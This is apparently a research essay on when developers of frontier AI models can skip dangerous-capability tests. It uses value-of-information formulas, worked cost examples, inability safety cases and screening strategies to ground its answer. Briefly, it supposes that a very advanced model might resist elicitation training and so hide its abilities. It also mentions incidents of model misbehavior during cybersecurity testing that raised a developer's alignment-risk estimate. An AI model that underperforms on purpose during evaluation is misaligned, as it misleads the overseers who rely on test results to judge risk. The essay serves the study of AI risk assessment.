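No later test appears to have shown that any of these models had crossed a capability threshold its developer had ruled out by comparison. This is weak evidence that the comparisons are reliable, because outsiders rarely run the tests that developers skipped. Even if someone had fully tested all five Anthropic models in the earlier table and found no wrong conclusions, the true error rate could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level.

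The closest thing to a reversal concerned alignment risk. In July 2026, Anthropic assessed Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had rated very low. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from very low to low because of incidents involving models' behavior during cybersecurity testing. When a reference model's rating rests on assumptions about a whole group of models, new evidence against those assumptions weakens every conclusion drawn from that rating.

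METR, an outside evaluator, says that it "may skip certain releases entirely" because of limited capacity, and warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026, it had no time horizon for Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. It had published GPT-5.4's result on 10 April, five weeks after that model's release and about two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5.5. METR did not claim that the skipped models were safe, but anyone who wanted to know their time horizons had to estimate them from other results.

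Mahajan and a co-author proposed that an existing organisation assign one to three people to run a standard set of safety tests whenever a major model comes out without a substantial system card. That would produce some of the missing evidence, but a team without special access could not repeat every test. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-5 before its release, the version with normal safeguards refused every prompt in the longer biology tests, so SecureBio could measure the model's ability on those tests only by using a version OpenAI had trained not to refuse.

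## When a prediction can replace a test

A test can reduce the harm from a release only if its result could change what the developer does. If a company would release a model with the same safeguards regardless of a biology test's result, the test cannot make that release safer, though it may help with later ones. A test is worth running when the chance that it changes the decision, multiplied by the loss that change would avoid, is greater than the cost of the test.

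### The value of a test

Decision theorists call the benefit of a test, before costs, its *value of information*. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as the amount by which a signal could reduce expected loss if someone used it optimally. In symbols,

v(S) = min_a E[loss(a, Y)] − E[min_a E[loss(a, Y) | S]],

where Y is the unknown fact (here, whether the model is above a danger threshold), a is the action and S is the test result. The first term is the expected loss from the best action chosen without the test. The second is the expected loss when the developer sees the result and then chooses. The value is never negative, because the developer can always ignore the result.

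Doctors face the same choice when they are unsure whether a patient has a disease and must decide whether to withhold treatment, treat, or test first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two probabilities of disease that separate these options. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test first only between them. At each threshold, the doctor is indifferent between the options on either side (*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*).

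In the analogy with medical testing, a dangerous ability is the disease and stronger safeguards are the treatment. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) gives the formulas. Let p be the probability that the model is above the danger threshold, b the benefit of safeguards on a dangerous model, l the loss from needless safeguards on a harmless one, and c the cost of the test. The test's sensitivity, Se, is the share of dangerous models it flags, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of harmless models it does not flag.

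Without a test, safeguards are worthwhile when p is above l/(l + b). If p is lower than that, the developer would otherwise release the model without them, and the value of the test is

p · Se · b − (1 − p)(1 − Sp) · l,

which is the gain from catching dangerous models minus the cost of false alarms. If p is higher, the developer would otherwise add the safeguards, and the value is

(1 − p) · Sp · l − p(1 − Se) · b,

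which is the saving from clearing harmless models minus the loss from wrongly clearing dangerous ones. Setting each expression equal to c gives the two thresholds:

testing threshold = ((1 − Sp)l + c)/((1 − Sp)l + Se · b),

test-treatment threshold = (Sp · l − c)/(Sp · l + (1 − Se)b).

Suppose safeguards would prevent a $5 million loss if a model is dangerous and waste $500,000 if it is harmless. A $50,000 test catches 90% of dangerous models and clears 95% of harmless ones. The test is then worth running only if the developer thinks the probability that the model is dangerous is between 1.7% and 44%. At 1%, the developer should release the model without the test or the safeguards, and at 60% it should add the safeguards without testing. Anthropic did something like the latter with Claude Haiku 5.5, when it applied safeguards against known biological weapons and left out the tests with human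 participants.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer measures a new model's scores on five tests and uses them to predict its score on a dangerous-capability test. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted later models' scores from five known scores, the median error was 4.83 points. If errors follow a bell curve, half of them lie within 0.6745 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 4.83/0.6745, or about 7.2 points. A model predicted to score 10 points below the danger threshold then has about an 8% chance of exceeding it.

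Suppose also that the test costs $50,000 and averts 90% of the loss when the model does exceed the threshold. Leaving out false alarms, the test is worth running if

0.08 × 0.9 × L > $50,000,

where L is the loss from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards. Testing pays once L is above roughly $0.7 million. With a 20-point margin, the chance of exceeding the threshold falls to 0.26%, and L must be above $21 million.

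Ten seed scores gave a median error of 2.57 points, which implies a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The table shows the same calculation for this standard deviation and for errors with a heavier tail, where the error in one prediction in 20 has a standard deviation of 20 points. The heavier tail raises the median error by no more than 0.2 points.

| Median error and margin | Chance of exceeding the threshold, bell curve | Testing pays if the loss is above | Chance with the heavier tail | Testing pays if the loss is above |
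|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.83 points, 10-point margin | 8.1% | $0.7 million | 9.3% | $0.6 million |
| 4.83 points, 20-point margin | 0.26% | $21 million | 1.0% | $5.3 million |
| 2.57 points, 10-point margin | 0.43% | $13 million | 2.0% | $2.8 million |
| 2.57 points, 20-point margin | 1 in 13 million | $730 billion | 0.8% | $7.0 million |

In the last row, the bell curve implies that a prediction method has only one chance in 13 million of missing by 20 points, which is not credible. With the heavier tail, the loss that justifies testing falls from $730 billion to $7 million. At a 10-point margin and a median error of 4.83 points, the choice of tail hardly matters, because ordinary errors are large enough to cross the threshold.

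The published medians are also too low for this purpose, because they count the seed scores as predictions with no error. The typical model in that experiment had 34 known scores, so 15% of its errors were zero by definition with five seed scores and 29% with ten. Correcting for this raises the standard deviation to about 8.9 points with five seed scores and 6.9 with ten. At a 10-point margin, testing then pays for itself above $0.4 million with five seed scores and $0.8 million with ten. Most of the apparent benefit of measuring ten scores instead of five disappears. These figures come from ordinary public benchmarks, and predictions for a test of biological weapons skills would probably be worse.

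The example also assumes that the developer would otherwise release the model without safeguards. If safeguards cost $500,000 and the test clears 95% of harmless models, then at an 8% risk the test is worth running only for losses between about $1 million and $48 million. For larger losses, the developer should add the safeguards without testing, because the test misses a tenth of dangerous models and so a pass wouldn't make it safe enough to omit them.

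Nobody can estimate L well for a catastrophe, so it is more useful to calculate the smallest loss that would justify the test and then judge whether the real loss might be larger. This threshold depends on whose loss is counted. In the first row, testing is worthwhile for society if the total loss is above about $700,000, but a developer that expects to bear only a tenth of the harm would skip the test unless the total loss was above about $7 million.

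### Conditions for skipping a test

Most of the conditions that make skipping a test reasonable affect the ratio of the margin to the standard deviation of the prediction error. A wide margin can therefore make up for predicting from a distantly related model. Being able to reverse a release instead reduces the loss from a miss, without changing the chance of one.

A larger potential loss requires a wider margin. With a standard deviation of 7.2 points and a loss of $10 million, the developer can skip the $50,000 test once the margin is above 18 points, or 25 with the heavier tail. For a loss of $1 billion, the margin must be above 28 points, or 61 with the heavier tail. A developer will rarely have a 61-point margin on a test scored from 0 to 100. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* adds that the threshold may be in the wrong place, which matters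 more the closer a model gets to it.

Margins also shrink after release, as users find better prompts and tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, suggests in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) leaving room for such improvements or treating results as valid for a limited time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that developers also leave a buffer for progress between evaluations, measured in effective compute or months.

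The prediction should come from recent, closely related models. Given the BenchPress results, a developer choosing a reference model should give more weight to similar patterns of scores than to a shared family name.

A close relative is of little help if the target ability doesn't follow the abilities that the developer has measured. Suppose models' scores on the target test have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the scores used for prediction correlate with them at r. The error that remains has a standard deviation of

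20 × √(1 − r²).

If scores on the predicted benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, the prediction error has a standard deviation of 4.9 points at a correlation of 0.97, 10.5 points at 0.85 and 15.7 points at 0.62. If the errors are normally distributed, a model predicted to score 10 points below the threshold has a 2%, 17% or 26% chance, respectively, of exceeding it. The 0.97 correlation was the median for best-matching pairs of public benchmarks, and 0.62 was the best match for a general safety benchmark. New kinds of input can also make predictions unreliable. For example, the Frontier Model Forum says a model that can help with laboratory work in a new way may need thorough testing even if its general scores are below the frontier.

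The reference model must have been tested well. If weak elicitation made its score 8 points too low, an apparent margin of 10 points is really 2, and the chance that the new model exceeds the threshold is 39% instead of 8%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will. If a developer skips the new model's test, any such error in the reference model's score carries over to the prediction.

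Changes in the training method are harder to quantify. Some members of the Frontier Model Forum are exploring whether they can test a version from late in training, then use automated measurements to check that further training has changed little. The Forum considers these techniques unreliable for now and says developers make conservative guesses about later gains. Giving the same model more computing time, as in GPT-5.4 Pro, is a smaller change than new reinforcement learning.

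A developer that controls access to a model can take it offline. Suppose a dangerous model would cause harm evenly over a year, but the developer would notice and withdraw it after a month. The loss would be a twelfth of the full-year loss, so the first test in the table would be worth its cost only if a full year of harm would cost more than about $8 million. This reasoning doesn't apply to sudden, severe harm, as the Forum points out, or to models whose parameters anyone can download. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, add that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model from the market. A release is therefore reversible in practice only if the developer would actually withdraw the model.

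### The argument from inability

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers maintain them from the start of a system's development until its retirement. For AI models, the simplest kind is an *inability argument*, that the model is too weak to cause serious harm even without safeguards. The AI Security Institute observes that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is implicitly making this argument.

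Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, break the argument into five claims:

1. A model that can't do the proxy tasks (safe stand-ins for dangerous work) can't do the dangerous work either.
2. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
3. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the abilities that the tasks require.
4. The model will still fail the tasks after it learns from use or people modify it.
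5. The red team, the specialists who look for ways to cause harm, is competitive with real attackers and with the model itself.

A developer that skips the test has evidence that a reference model failed the proxy tasks, but no direct evidence that the new model fails them. Goemans and colleagues use the term *substitution* for replacing a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. Their safety case template for cyberattacks already includes one substitution, from failure on hacking exercises to inability in real attacks. Skipping the test adds another, from the reference model to the new one, and the developer has to justify both.

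Elicitation is probably the weakest part of the argument. Clymer and colleagues note that fine-tuning can fail because there are too few examples, or because the model would solve the task differently from the people who wrote them. A very advanced model might even resist the training. Goemans and colleagues point out that a government could fine-tune a model on a private collection of security flaws that evaluators have never seen. Both groups recommend a safety margin. Clymer and colleagues apply one even to GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, because nobody can fully rule out that better software around a model will make it dangerous.

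The choice of tasks is another weak point. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators may have a commercial incentive to pick tasks on which the model does badly. A developer choosing a reference model could have a similar incentive. They also suggest testing only the "easiest" ways to cause harm, since a model that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with sophisticated ones. This is reasonable if tasks get harder for models in the same order as for people. But Haiku 5.5 predicted RNA properties better than two stronger models did. A skilled attacker could also do the easy steps alone and use a model only for the hard one.

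Confidence in a conclusion falls quickly when it depends on several uncertain claims. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox et al., 2025) examines a small part of the cyber argument with seven components. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need to be 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If the five claims above and the comparison with a reference model are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is about 74%.

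A harmless model stays harmless even if the argument for its safety is faulty, so the other 26% is not the chance that the model is dangerous. But if 2% of models with a faulty argument are dangerous, that adds about half a percentage point of risk, twice the 0.26% calculated from the bell curve for a 20-point margin. When the margin is wide, a mistake in the reasoning may therefore be a greater danger than an unusually large prediction error.

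Barrett and colleagues suggest supporting the same claim with separate arguments. If a comparison with a tested model and a short direct test are each right 90% of the time and fail independently, at least one is right 99% of the time. They won't be fully independent if both rely on the same weak prompts. Still, a comparison seems more useful as a second line of evidence than as the only one.

Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on them and that later ones would need other arguments, such as that safeguards prevent harm. This has partly happened, as Anthropic and OpenAI already treat some models as having reached their lower thresholds for biology and use inability arguments mainly for the higher ones. The Frontier Model Forum says a developer can also show that a new model is similar to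 one that existing safeguards have made safe, provided the new model has the same safeguards. The developer must still test how well those safeguards work on the new model, because models with similar capabilities may not be equally resistant to attack.

### Cheaper ways to test

A developer has options between a full test and no test. Suppose it plans to release four models, each with an 8% chance of being above the danger threshold and the same possible loss. It could first run a quick $2,000 screening test on each model. Suppose the screening test flags 98% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the full test's.

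| Approach | Expected cost | Share of the loss averted |
|---|---|---|
| Full test of every model | $200,000 | 90% |
| Quick screen of every model, with a full test for those it flags | $60,000 | 88% |
| Full test of one model chosen at random | $50,000 | 22.5% |
| Full test of the strongest model only | $50,000 | 22.5% to 90% |

Screening first costs less than a third as much as testing everything and averts nearly as much loss. The expected cost per model is

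c₁ + (chance that the screen flags the model) × c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two tests. Böttcher and Felder show that the order of two such tests changes only their expected cost, not the information they provide. The first test should therefore be cheap and rarely give a positive result. Going straight to the full test is better only if the loss is above about $24 million, because the screen's occasional misses then cost more than it saves.

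*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) recommends that regulators start with simple tests and move to harder ones when the results are unclear or suggest danger. Under EU law, a regulator may require an evaluation only if no equally effective one is less burdensome and if the burden doesn't clearly outweigh the benefit. In the paper's cybersecurity example, the evaluator starts with HonestCyberEval, which shows the model the section of code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to find flaws by itself. One that succeeds might still be harmless, so it goes on to BountyBench, which is closer to an expert's working conditions, or to CyberGym, which covers more flaws and costs the most.

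A failure on an easy test is informative only if the model had suitable prompts and performed as well as it could. METR's template for smaller developers therefore lets them rule out a dangerous ability only if the model fails a task that the ability requires, even after someone has tried as hard to make it succeed as a malicious person with full access might.

Testing releases at random prevents little loss directly, but it shows how accurate the developer's predictions are. Twenty results would give the standard deviation of the prediction error to within about 16%, if errors follow a bell curve. If the developer tested only surprising or worrying models, it would get a distorted picture of its errors. It can still test riskier models more often, as long as every model has a known chance of selection and the analysis corrects for the unequal chances. Random tests are much less useful for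 measuring rare disasters, because showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of models are dangerous would take about 300 tests in a row without finding a dangerous model.

Testing only the strongest model in a family saves a developer more tests the more closely the other models resemble it. In a family of four, one test is enough if its result holds for every model, but it covers only the tested model if the models' dangerous abilities are unrelated.

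Suppose the strongest model in a family scores 15 points below the threshold on a test whose error has a standard deviation of 4 points. Its chance of being above the threshold is about 1 in 11,000. Three smaller, untested models are predicted to score 8 points lower, but their actual strengths vary around that prediction with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each has about a 1.6% chance of being above the threshold, and the chance that at least one of them is above it is nearly 5%. Almost all the remaining risk comes from these untested models. The developer could reduce it by giving every model in the family a quick test in each dangerous field, then giving the full test to whichever model leads in that field.

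The Frontier Model Forum also suggests that developers could run the most expensive studies, such as trials with human participants, periodically to measure the overall risk from current AI, then apply the results to representative models. This is sensible for an eight-week trial, but the results become outdated as models improve.

### Keeping predictions accurate

Skipping tests has another downside, which the calculation for a single release leaves out. Developers use the results of current tests to make later predictions. If they skip tests whenever their predictions look reliable, the predictions will gradually become less reliable, and nobody will have the test results needed to detect the decline.

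Suppose a developer's last full test had a standard deviation of 4 points, and each later release differs from its prediction by a further 5 points, independently of the others. After k releases without a test, the standard deviation of the prediction is

√(4² + 5²k).

For models predicted to be 15 points below the threshold, the chance of exceeding it is 1.0% at the first release, 3.2% at the second, 5.8% at the third and 8.2% at the fourth. If the loss would be $2 million, the $50,000 test is worth its cost once the chance is above 2.8%, so the developer should skip the test at the first release and run it at the second. Rules can limit this growth in uncertainty by requiring a new evaluation after a fixed time or a fixed increase in compute, even when no single release looks alarming.

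Published results also help other developers, who can add them to the tables they use for their own predictions. The company that pays for the test gets only part of this benefit, so it will probably publish too few results. Zeng and Papailiopoulos add that benchmark results influence what developers choose to improve, so a weakness that nobody measures is less likely to get attention.

The main reply is that testing capacity is limited. According to the Frontier Model Forum, comparisons based mostly on automated benchmarks take days, while a closer assessment of a model near a threshold can take a couple of weeks or longer. Specialists who spend two weeks on a model that is almost certainly harmless can't spend them on a more worrying one, so the cost of a test includes the benefit of the test it displaces. If the same team could avert an expected loss of $200,000 by testing another model,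 the break-even point for the first test in the worked example rises from $0.7 million to $2.7 million.

Limited specialist time is a strong reason to skip expensive tests with human experts, but a weak reason to skip automated tests, which use little of it. A company can also add capacity by hiring more evaluators or giving outside organisations access. Even with a fixed team, it can reserve some tests for keeping its predictions accurate. A developer with 25 releases a year and time for ten full tests could use eight on the models with the highest expected loss and two on models chosen at random from the rest. It would give up only the guaranteed tests of the models ranked ninth and tenth, which would have averted the least loss of the ten.
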